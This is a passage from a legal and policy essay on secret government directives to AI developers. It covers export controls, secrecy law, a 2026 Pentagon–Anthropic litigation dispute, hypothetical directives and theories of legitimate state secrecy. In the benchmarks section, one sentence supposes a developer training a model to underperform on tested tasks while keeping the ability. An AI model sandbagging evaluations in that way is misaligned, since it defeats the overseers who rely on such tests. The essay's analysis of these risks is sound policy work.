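The Commerce Department can impose export controls by sending a letter to a single company. In August 2022 it told the chipmaker Nvidia by letter that it needed licenses to sell two AI chips to China, and the public learned of the letter from Nvidia's filing with the securities regulator. The rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a control on a model can affect a developer's own staff. Officials can use these controls to stop a release, but not to order a company to build something.

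The two secrecy statutes also only impose restrictions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a defense agency can ask the Patent Office to block a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, for a year at a time. Inventors who disobey can be imprisoned. Several thousand such orders are in force. But the process generally starts with a patent application, and developers usually protect their trained models and methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

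The Atomic Energy Act reaches further, but only on a narrower subject. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after others published similar material.

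The nuclear secrecy law could cover a model's answer if it described a nuclear weapon design, but it would not cover the model's existence, its other abilities or an agency's instructions about it. Congress would need to pass a new law to make advanced AI research secret from the moment it is created, and that law would itself be public, as the nuclear one is.

### How clearly Congress has to speak

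A president who wants to direct developers will often have to rely on a statute that does not mention AI. The U.S. Supreme Court made this harder in February 2026, when it struck down Trump's worldwide tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Six justices held that these words did not include the power to tax imports. No earlier president had used the act for tariffs in its almost 50 years.

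The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the *major questions doctrine*, which requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the act was enough to decide the case. So a majority rejected the tariffs, but only three justices relied on the clear authorization requirement, and Roberts left open how it would apply to other powers that touch foreign affairs.

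Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, draws a test from Gorsuch's opinion, which is whether the president has any constitutional power of his own to act if a statute doesn't authorize him to. For peacetime tariffs, the government admitted that he had none. Del Terzo thinks the same is true of export controls on civilian technology, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Technology with clear military uses is a harder case, since the president commands the forces that would use it or have to defend against it.

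Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, called this kind of sorting "jurisprudentially chaotic". His complaint fits frontier AI, because the same model can write advertising copy and plan cyberattacks. Even so, the test separates the easy cases. A president can rely on his own powers when he orders the NSA to use a model, but has very little to rely on when he orders a civilian company to redesign its product. The doctrine may protect a single developer less, though, because judges have used it against programs that affected millions of people or billions of dollars. It would apply more naturally to a hidden licensing system for the whole industry.

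Other courts have also become less willing to defer. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes the tariff ruling as the starkest example yet of a shift in how judges treat emergency statutes. On December 4, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to reconsider a ruling against an Energy Department emergency order that a Michigan coal plant stay open. The plant's owner had planned to retire it, according to Goldberg (2026), *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*. Ordering a company to keep a plant running is much closer to directing an AI developer than imposing a tariff is.

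### Statutes, money and committees

A directive cannot authorize what a statute forbids, unless the matter belongs to the president alone. The Supreme Court applied this rule to secret military orders as early as 1804. Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, but the president's instructions also covered ships sailing from them. Captain George Little obeyed, seized a ship that had left a French port, and had to pay damages to its owner (*Little v. Barreme*). In principle, officials who carry out a secret AI directive run a similar risk, although in practice a favorable legal opinion would now protect them from prosecution. John Yoo's opinion on Stellar Wind shows how easily a lawyer can argue an order out of Jackson's third category when nobody else checks the reasoning.

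Secret programs also need money. Del Terzo notes that the president has no power of his own to spend federal funds, so diverting money is even harder to defend than imposing a tariff. For intelligence work, Congress also requires that it specifically authorize the funds, which it does largely in a classified annex. This prevents an agency from building a large AI program without any lawmaker knowing about the budget line, but a broadly worded line could still cover a function that no lawmaker has considered. Taxpayers can't force disclosure, because the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Richardson* (1974) that a citizen could not sue to see the CIA's accounts.

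The president must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned and any that are illegal. Officials must notify the defense committees 30 days before starting a special access program, the category for the Pentagon's most closely held projects. These duties are stronger than anything Congress had in 1947. But they depend on the kind of work, and a White House task force that gathers no intelligence may not have to report to these committees at all. An executive lawyer who decides whether testing private AI models is an intelligence activity also decides whether a report is due.

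### Orders that nobody can challenge

A person needs a concrete injury to sue, and secrecy makes an injury hard to prove. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four, holding that their fear was too speculative. They could not show that the government had intercepted their calls because it would not tell them whether it had.

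One charity, the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, did have proof. In 2004 officials accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a classified document about surveillance of the charity. An appeals court ruled that the lawyers could not use the document or their memory of it because of the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would harm national security. A judge later found for the charity on public evidence alone, but the charity lost on appeal in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed that kind of claim against the government.

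A company that receives a secret order is better placed to challenge it, because the order is its proof, but the public may still hear nothing. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with a secret directive to help with warrantless surveillance, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo argued its case before the surveillance court and a secret appeals court, lost in 2008, and could not reveal its role until 2013. Congress had authorized such directives by statute and allowed companies to challenge them. The case is the best precedent for secret direction of a technology company, but it concerned help with collecting messages, not changes to the company's main product.

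### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far the government can push a developer in practice. Anthropic's contract terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

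On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that Claude is essential to it. The government never invoked the act against the company, so no court has ruled on whether the act allows such an order.

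On February 27 Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. His department issued formal designations under two statutes a few days later. Both announcements were social media posts, so the orders were public, but the government was less open about its reasons. Officials wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the decision on March 2, after the announcements, and did not show Anthropic the supporting papers until the company sued.

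Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress had assigned the two statutes to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures under her jurisdiction in March and ruled mostly for the company on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had done so without first giving the company a hearing. The statute before her concerns risks from an "adversary", and she held that a supplier openly negotiating its terms was not one. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. He had notified Congress but did not say which milder measures his department had considered, although the law requires an explanation. Lin refused to assume that a full explanation would have made no difference.

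Lin rejected the argument closest to *Youngstown*, Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order all agencies to stop using its products. She held that Anthropic had not shown he clearly exceeded his background constitutional authority. A president can usually tell agencies which software to avoid. Trump's order failed because of its motive and the lack of a hearing, not because its subject was outside his authority.

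The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in the other case. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

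According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on military systems. The judges relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model and possible updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's speech.

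Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the government could now designate as a risk any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked. Her reading is more convincing, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading would make nearly every developer a risk. The National Law Review makes a similar point about software companies that can cut off a customer for not paying.

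The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, since they concern different statutes and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the statute in her case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the second ruling does not bar the company from working with the rest of the government. The courts do disagree about the Pentagon's motive, which decided the First Amendment claim.

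On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the company, arguing that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons later. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in early December, and the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems in the meantime.

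The June export controls were a separate exercise of power, and no court has reviewed them. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from any foreign national, inside or outside the country. This came ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, so a rule about foreign nationals cut off everyone's access until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

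Officials have therefore shown that they can exclude a developer from defense work and, at least temporarily, stop a release, but they have not established that they can make a developer build or change a model. Most of these measures could not have stayed secret for long, because contractors and customers had to act on them, but the policy behind them could have. A classified directive might require procurement officials to exclude any developer that restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance. The company would receive a supply-chain risk notice and might never learn the real reason.

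Congress has made this easier than it should be. Under the statute in the California case, the defense secretary can limit what he discloses about an exclusion if he finds in writing that national security requires it. If he limits disclosure, the law bars federal courts from reviewing the exclusion. Hegseth announced his decision publicly, and Lin used his words as evidence against him. A secretary who limited disclosure instead might have kept the same decision out of court.

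### Three invented directives

The same four questions apply to any secret directive: where the power to issue it comes from, which statute restricts it, who must be told, and who could sue. The three directives below are hypothetical.

Suppose first that a president secretly orders the NSA to use a frontier model to sort intercepted foreign messages and choose which ones analysts read. The order would have a strong legal basis and fall in Jackson's first category, because Congress has made the NSA responsible for signals intelligence and the president has his own powers over defense and foreign affairs. If the messages were collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the surveillance court must approve the rules for handling Americans' communications. Some of those rules restrict searches for Americans' messages, and government lawyers would have to decide whether a model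 that reads every message counts as searching for them.

That decision is the part most likely to become secret law. If the surveillance court made it, the government would have to release at least a summary, but a Justice Department opinion could stay hidden. The intelligence committees should hear about the program if it is significant. Hardly anyone could sue, since foreigners abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights and Americans would face the same obstacle as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. A criminal defendant might be able to challenge the surveillance, because prosecutors must disclose when their evidence comes from it. On the whole, a president could lawfully issue this directive and keep most of it secret.

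A standing analysis of domestic political groups would be very different. Suppose a president orders an intelligence agency to have a model continuously read the posts, donations and event listings of American political groups and keep profiles of their leaders. The CIA could not do it, because the law bars it from internal security functions. The commander-in-chief power would not help either. In 1972 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a president needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even to protect national security (*United States v. U.S. District Court*). The FBI has broad authority to investigate crimes, but an order covering groups suspected of no crime would go well beyond that authority.

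The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main statutory obstacle. It forbids agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned expressly allows it or the records fall within authorized law enforcement. Agencies must also announce in the *Federal Register* every system of records that they search by name, so a secret database of political leaders could be illegal simply because it was never announced. An official who willfully keeps an unannounced system commits a crime.

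Both protections have gaps, so "all lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds. A secret legal opinion could interpret "law enforcement" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, as earlier opinions did with "relevant". The publication duty depends on searching by name or another identifier, but a model could find the same people by topic. The warrant rule also offers little protection when the government analyzes public posts. Anthropic similarly argued to the Pentagon that AI enables surveillance of Americans that existing law "was not written to address".

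The agency would have to tell the intelligence committees about the program, and should report it as illegal if its lawyers thought it was. The people it watched could sue if they found out and could show harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit over Army surveillance of political activity because the plaintiffs claimed only that the program discouraged them from speaking. They knew about it because a former Army intelligence officer, Christopher Pyle, had exposed it in a magazine. Fewer people would be able to expose a program run mostly by software. Secrecy could protect this directive for years even though it would probably be unlawful.

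Finally, suppose a president orders a named developer to build a model that only the government may run, trained to pursue aims set out in a classified document. If the company agrees, a classified contract is enough, and the legal questions are mostly about money and the model's eventual purpose. If it refuses, the president's best legal basis is the Defense Production Act. But the company can argue that it does not supply such a product, and Congress has not clearly said that the act lets a president order an unwilling firm to invent something. Without the statute, the president would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills.

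The closest modern precedent also favors the developer. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, arguing in part that forcing engineers to write code violates the First Amendment, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone. The constitutional question is still open. In a drug case that year, a judge in Brooklyn refused to make Apple help unlock a phone, noting that Congress had considered giving the government such power and had not done so.

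Somebody also has to train the model to pursue any secret aims, so either the company's cleared staff read the document or the government does that part of the training itself. In the second case, the developer supplies an ordinary model, and the most sensitive step becomes part of the government's use of it, where the president's power is greatest and no outsider has to know. A president with good lawyers would probably choose that route. If the model were for covert action, he would need a written finding, and if the work were a special access program at the Pentagon, officials would have to notify the defense committees before starting.

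The developer could sue over a compulsory order, since it would know about the order and have to comply with it. A company that had signed a secret contract would have a weaker case. The Supreme Court ruled in 1876 that the estate of a spy hired by President Lincoln could not sue for his pay, because the lawsuit would reveal the arrangement (*Totten v. United States*). In 2011 the Court left a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft unresolved because neither side could argue its case without state secrets (*General Dynamics v. United States*). People affected by the model's decisions would have even less chance in court, because they would not know that the model existed or what aims the government had given it.

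## What secrecy can legitimately protect

A president may have the legal power to keep a directive secret without having a good reason to. To classify information under the current rules, officials need only expect its disclosure to cause some damage to national security, and they judge the damage themselves. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed stricter tests. The best known, from Immanuel Kant, Dennis Thompson and David Pozen, all leave officials some room to evade them.

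### Kant's publicity test

Kant proposed his test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he thought an action affecting other people's rights was wrong if its *maxim*, the principle behind it, was incompatible with publicity. In one of his examples, a large state wants to absorb a smaller one because the smaller one divides its territory. It cannot announce this principle, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would step in. Kant took this as a sign that the principle was unjust.

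To apply the test, officials imagine announcing their principle to a rational public, but they do not have to publish anything. The test can show that a principle is unjust but not that it is just, because a despot with nothing to fear could announce almost anything.

Taken literally, the test also condemns too much. If the police announce the date of a raid on the local mafia, they will find nobody there, but that does not make the raid unjust. David Luban, a legal philosopher who reworked the test in 1996, observed that the result depends on how generally officials describe their action. A policy of raiding suspected criminals without warning passes the test, even though a plan to raid a particular house on Tuesday fails it. He also suggested that failing the test counts against a policy only if people would thwart it at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Citizens who resist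 a violation of their rights have such reasons, unlike mafiosi who run from the police.

With Luban's changes, an official can apply the test in two steps. First, she describes the policy in general terms and imagines announcing it. Second, if announcing it would make it fail, she asks whether the people who defeated it would be justified. If so, she drops the policy.

Nobody has fixed how general the description of a policy should be, so an official whose policy fails the test can describe it more vaguely until it passes. "Collecting records relevant to terrorism investigations" passed easily, since it was close to the public wording of section 215, while "collecting nearly everyone's telephone records" would probably have failed. A sensible correction is to describe the policy specifically enough that the people it affects could recognize themselves in it. Someone must still judge what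 is specific enough, and that is usually the person who wants the policy.

### Secrecy that the public has agreed to

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Thompson treated secrecy as a conflict within democracy. Voters cannot hold officials to account for things they know nothing about, but some policies that voters might well support would fail if officials disclosed them. Asking the public to approve a particular secret gives it away, a problem Thompson compared to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Pozen points out in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that officials can therefore never be certain the public would have agreed.

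A policy's need for secrecy is a weak justification on its own, since most frauds need secrecy too. Mokrosinska, in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that necessity does not make executive secrecy legitimate. According to a 2026 post on the Blog of the APA, a philosophy site, a government claiming emergency powers of secrecy must also name a principle that permits it to set aside the normal limits on its power.

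Thompson's other justification is that the public has agreed to the secrecy. In 1996, he and the political theorist Amy Gutmann turned this into a rule that officials may keep the details of a policy secret but must disclose the policy itself and the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens can then debate the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) gives the example of secret prisons. Under the rule, a government would need public approval to have such prisons but would not have to discuss any particular one.

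*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) offers a deeper reason for drawing the line there. People generally accept that a democratic government's decisions can bind them even when they disagree with the decisions or have never read them. On this view, citizens authorize a set of rules for making decisions, so a decision can have authority even if its contents are secret. But citizens must know the rules and be able to find out whether officials have followed them. Even this defense of state secrecy therefore requires the government to publish the limits on its secrecy.

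Sagar's objection to Gutmann and Thompson's rule is that explaining a secret can itself do harm, and the executive decides how much to explain. An official can refuse to disclose even the general policy by claiming that this would reveal too much, and outsiders cannot check that claim without seeing the secret. If they insist on reasons, they may get only very vague ones.

Sagar's main evidence was the US intelligence budget. In the half century before his 2007 article, the government repeatedly refused to publish even the total. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, warned Congress that publishing a single figure would immediately start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that this debate would soon lead to the details. Congress ordered the government to publish the total in 2007, and officials have released it every year since without a detailed breakdown. So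 Sagar was right that the executive cannot be trusted to estimate the harm disclosure would do, but Congress could overrule the estimate because it knew there was a budget to ask about.

### Deep and shallow secrets

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between deep and shallow secrets in 1988. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance but not what was said, the secret is shallow. If she does not know the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and she cannot decide whether to ask about it. Gutmann and Thompson later applied the distinction to governments.

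Pozen thought the distinction between deep and shallow secrets needed refining, because a government has many parts and a secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others. He measures depth by how many people know of the secret, who they are, how much they know, and when they learn of it. His example is an imaginary CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House aides know, the secret is very deep, because they are likely to think alike and are used to keeping secrets. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would add little to the number who know, but the lawyers might well object that the plot was illegal. Telling the public the day after the killing would hardly make the secret shallower, since nobody could influence the decision any more.

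The classified annex that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 shows how the measures work.

| Measure | A secret is deeper when | Trump's annex |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know | Few people know that it exists | Any reader of the memorandum knows that he ordered one |
| Who they are | They are similar officials with similar interests | He did not say who would write it |
| How much they know | Outsiders cannot estimate its contents | Outsiders know only that it concerns "sensitive national security issues" |
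| When they know | They learn of it after officials have settled the policy | The public heard of the plan in advance, but not when it could read the contents |

Pozen calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know they are missing relevant information and have some ability to estimate what it is. Citizens know the annex is being withheld but have little ability to estimate what it says. John Yoo's opinion on Stellar Wind was a much deeper secret while it stayed hidden, because the public had no reason to suspect the program and even the NSA's general counsel could not read the legal argument.

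As a working rule, officials should make every secret as shallow as they can without revealing what they need to protect. Congress can help by requiring *second-order disclosure*, in which agencies publish what types of activity they carry out, why, by what process and under what legal authority. Sweden goes further by making agencies keep an official register of their documents, so people can see that a document exists even if they cannot read it. Freedom of information requests are much less useful against deep secrets, because a requester has to describe the record she wants.

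Pozen concedes that his hardest problem is deciding how broadly to describe a secret. During the Second World War everyone expected the US government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone expected an atomic bomb. The project was a shallow secret if described as weapons research, but a deep one if described as nuclear research. Pozen has no general answer, though he suggests asking whether the public had meaningful notice. He applies this test to the secret wartime radiation experiments on people, which the public had no reason to expect when it agreed to a war.

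### Secrecy about secrecy

A government can also hide its rules for deciding what to hide. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, defended something close to this. He thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should be kept "comparatively secret" because ordinary people would misuse it. Luban called this view "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

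Intelligence agencies use a milder form of secrecy called a *Glomar response*, in which they refuse to confirm or deny that a requested record exists because either answer would reveal the secret. If someone asks the CIA for its file on a particular foreign minister, admitting that there is a file could expose an informant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these refusals as compatible with Kant's test, provided the public can debate the permitted grounds for them and procedural checks exist. Citizens know that such refusals happen and roughly why, even if they cannot tell whether a particular refusal conceals a record.

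Mokrosinska's argument explains why it is worse for a government to hide a secret's existence as well as its contents. When a government labels something "classified", it tells people not to look for it or disclose it, and they can obey because they know about the label. It cannot give that instruction about a secret whose existence it hides, so in her view the restriction has no authority over them. Manes takes a similar position on law, and his first principle for reform is "no secrets about the scope of secret law".

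### Interests that justify secrecy, and some that don't

People who disagree about these theories mostly accept the same short list of interests that secrecy can protect. Governments may protect intelligence sources and methods, because an exposed informant could be killed and a target who learns of a wiretap will change phones. They may hide ongoing operations and weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, such as an unrepaired flaw in a military network. They may also protect private and commercial data entrusted to them.

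Candid advice is the most debatable case for secrecy. Pozen explains that officials who expect privacy find it easier to change their minds, take risks and resist narrow interest groups. Officials who fear exposure may also stop writing things down. But this argument no longer applies once an agency adopts a recommendation as its rule, because publishing the rule itself doesn't limit anyone's freedom to discuss ideas openly.

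Most of these interests also weaken with time, and secrecy that continues after that needs another reason. A raid ends, an engineer repairs a flaw, and a government that has chosen a supplier has less need to hide the competing bids.

Secrecy cannot legitimately protect officials from embarrassment. Sagar describes a 1957 cartoon in which two worried officials who have botched a job wonder whether to stamp the file secret or top secret. Publicity would hurt them only because the public would be right to blame them, so their secret fails Luban's version of the test.

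Illegality is also not a good reason to keep a program secret, because we can't reasonably assume that citizens who passed a law agreed to let officials secretly break it. Pozen expects illegal programs to be deeper secrets than lawful ones, since people assume that officials follow the law. But Condon, a law professor, warns that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct. Announcing that a program is classified does not make it lawful, which limits what we can learn from Pozen's measures.

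The existence of a power also does not qualify. The government has a more serious argument here, since enemies may take precautions if they learn what an agency is allowed to do, but officials can usually publish a legal power and keep the technical capability secret. Foreign governments know that the NSA is allowed to intercept their messages, but this does not tell them which ciphers it can break or whose phones it is monitoring. The exception is a power written so narrowly that it reveals the capability, and a more general description would often solve that.

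### How much officials overclassify

Officials often classify information unnecessarily. Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, wrote in a memorandum of October 5, 2026 that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications" and keep others in the department from using vital data. According to ExecutiveGov, an Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent overclassification, and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions.

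These figures describe the Pentagon, and the backlog does not show how many of its pages deserved protection. Estimates of how much officials overclassify are older and rougher. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official responsible for security, told a House subcommittee that the share might be about half.

Executive branch agencies reported 23,421,098 classification actions in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time. Sagar warns against reading too much into such totals, because a government with more genuine secrets would also classify more. Feinberg's complaint is better evidence, because the Pentagon has little reason to exaggerate its own mistakes and he was worried about military efficiency rather than open government.

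The backlog also weakens the argument that secrecy is cheap. An agency saves money by classifying whole categories of documents without examining each one, but someone has to review them eventually.

Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents, with a limited version due within 180 days. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions. It could reduce inconsistency, but if its designers train it on past decisions, it could repeat the mistakes in those decisions much faster, and officials may find it harder to challenge a label that the department's reference supports.

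### Sorting the AI cases

The three tests give fairly similar answers for government AI. Officials can justify hiding many technical details, but rarely the rules.

| Case | What officials may keep secret | What they should publish | What stays disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and their security | Weights of closed models; unrepaired flaws in their protection | Who must protect them, and to what general standard | Very little |
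| Benchmark questions | Questions in use; working methods of attack | The skills tested; old questions that are safe to release | How outsiders can check the quality of a secret test |
| Threshold for a covered model | Questions and scoring details | The types of model and abilities covered; how to get and contest a decision | The exact cutoff |
| Test results | Unrepaired flaws; trade secrets | That a test took place; its general findings | Results for unreleased models, and how long to delay them |
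| Agencies that may use a model | Particular units and operations | The agencies, and the functions they use AI for | Naming the model behind a sensitive system |
| Prohibited uses | Tactical limits that an enemy could exploit | Limits that protect the public | Limits on weapons |
| Approval of exceptions | Facts about a current operation | Who approves exceptions, on what grounds and how often | Counts so small that they reveal an operation |
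| Purpose of a program | Targets, methods and timing | The function it serves | Programs whose purpose would reveal a breakthrough |

Model weights are the clearest case for secrecy. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards. Publishing them would give a rival the model, while citizens would learn very little about government policy. This argument does not apply to open models, whose weights are already public, although an agency may have good reason to keep its changes to one secret.

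Whether to disclose which agencies may use AI is also a fairly easy question, because the Pentagon already discloses much of this. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks. If the military can disclose that, the government would struggle to justify hiding whether a civilian agency uses AI to investigate people. It is harder to decide whether to name the exact model inside a weapon or intelligence system, since an enemy could study a copy for weaknesses.

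### Thresholds and benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks, and it loses much of its value once developers can train on it. A model trained on the answers may get a high score from memory. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could also train its model to do badly on the tested tasks while keeping the underlying ability. In cyber benchmarks, the tasks may include methods that a criminal could use. These risks justify hiding the questions while the government is still using them.

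But outsiders cannot judge a test they have never seen. The questions might be too easy, or measure something other than the danger officials care about. Testers could publish a few examples and release old questions when they replace them, as examination boards do. They could also let independent specialists with clearance review the whole set, though the public would then have to trust the specialists.

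A threshold, unlike a benchmark, determines whom a rule covers. Developers need to know the threshold while planning a model, when they can still hire security staff or change the release date. Under Trump's June order, a company can ask whether its model is covered and get an answer that doesn't reveal the test. But by then the company may already have spent a great deal on the model, and nobody outside can check whether officials treat similar models alike.

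Governments have published AI thresholds before. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its strictest category for general-purpose models. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training starts, and publishing the threshold reveals no test questions. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. That is a good reason to test abilities directly, but such tests rely on questions that governments may be tempted to keep secret.

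Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows both the danger of a predictable test and the value of a public standard. The procedure for the official emissions test was public, and the company programmed its cars to recognize the test and reduce pollution fully only while it was running. But the legal emissions limits were also public, so when researchers from West Virginia University measured the cars on the road, they could see that the cars polluted far more than the law allowed. If the limits had been secret, the researchers would have had nothing to compare their measurements with.

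The best compromise is for officials to describe publicly the ability that makes a model covered, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, while keeping the test tasks and scoring secret. They should also publish any exclusions. Semafor notes a report in Politico that the government's reviews would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software. Officials could have announced these limits without revealing any test questions, but they left them in the withheld framework.

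People still disagree about whether the exact cutoff should be secret. Developers could aim just below a published score, and publishing it might show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. The worry about gaming is weak while reviews are voluntary, because a developer can avoid review by not asking for one. If Congress made reviews compulsory, developers would have more reason to cheat but also a much stronger claim to know the rule, since the government could punish them for breaking it. A compulsory system would probably have to publish a cutoff that developers could apply themselves, even if some gamed it.

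### Results, limits and exceptions

Officials should not classify an entire set of test results just because one part is dangerous. If a test shows that a model can break into a particular brand of power station controller, the government should hide the method until the manufacturer has repaired the flaw. It can still say that it tested the model and found serious cyber abilities. Results for unreleased models are more contested, because they may reveal a company's plans. Publishing them only after the model's release would address most of that concern, but the delay could become permanent if the company only uses the model internally.

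Most bans on particular uses of AI pass the publicity tests. If a president forbids agencies to use AI to profile peaceful political groups, publishing the ban will not help anyone get around it, while keeping it secret leaves the people it protects with no way to notice a violation. Military limits are harder to judge, because an enemy who knows that a weapon must wait for a human to approve each shot may try to attack during the delay or jam the connection. That could justify hiding the technical procedure. It is a weaker reason for hiding whether human approval is required at all, since voters can reasonably want to decide that, although a military planner might answer that this fact is all the enemy needs.

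A prohibition also means little if officials can waive it in secret. The public should know who can approve exceptions and on what grounds, even when the facts of a particular case must stay secret for a time. The public knows from NSPM-11 who can grant waivers, but not how many they have granted. Pozen describes a proposal by the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser to require the president to announce in the *Federal Register* whenever he modifies or waives a published executive order. The same rule would suit AI waivers. If there were very few waivers, officials could report a range or delay the count so that the number did not reveal an operation.

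### The purpose of a program

Officials can usually describe a program's purpose without exposing its targets. If the government also reviews frontier models to improve its own cyberattacks, as Semafor's columnist suggested, it has good reason to hide which abilities it is studying and which foreign systems it might attack. Hiding the offensive purpose is much harder to justify. Some developers might refuse to volunteer their models if they knew about it, and they would be entitled to refuse. Under Luban's version of Kant's test, a policy is wrong if it depends on keeping people from making that choice.

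The atomic bomb is the best counterexample to the view that governments should always disclose a program's purpose. If the United States had announced the project's purpose in 1942, Germany would have learned that American scientists thought a bomb was possible. Any description vague enough to avoid that risk would have been too vague to inform the public. A future government might make a similar argument about an AI program that depends on a scientific breakthrough. The argument is strongest for a wartime project with a definite end, but most government AI programs will be permanent, so their purpose could stay secret indefinitely.

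## What a public charter is and what one for government AI would say

A public charter is a published, binding set of the rules officials work under. It is usually a statute, because a legislature can bind officials and has to do so openly. Officials seldom have a good reason to hide these rules. In the 1980s, Britain and Canada wrote charters for security services that had worked under ministers' directives. Congress tried to write one for the US intelligence agencies in 1978 and failed, and it has not written one for government AI.

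### The clauses of a charter

A full charter has six clauses.

| Clause | What it settles | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | What the body may do, and who can add to the list | Britain's Security Service Act 1989 |
| Limits | What officials may do to people, and under what conditions | The European Court of Human Rights on foreseeable law |
| Authority | Who gives the body orders, and in what form | Canada's CSIS Act of 1984 |
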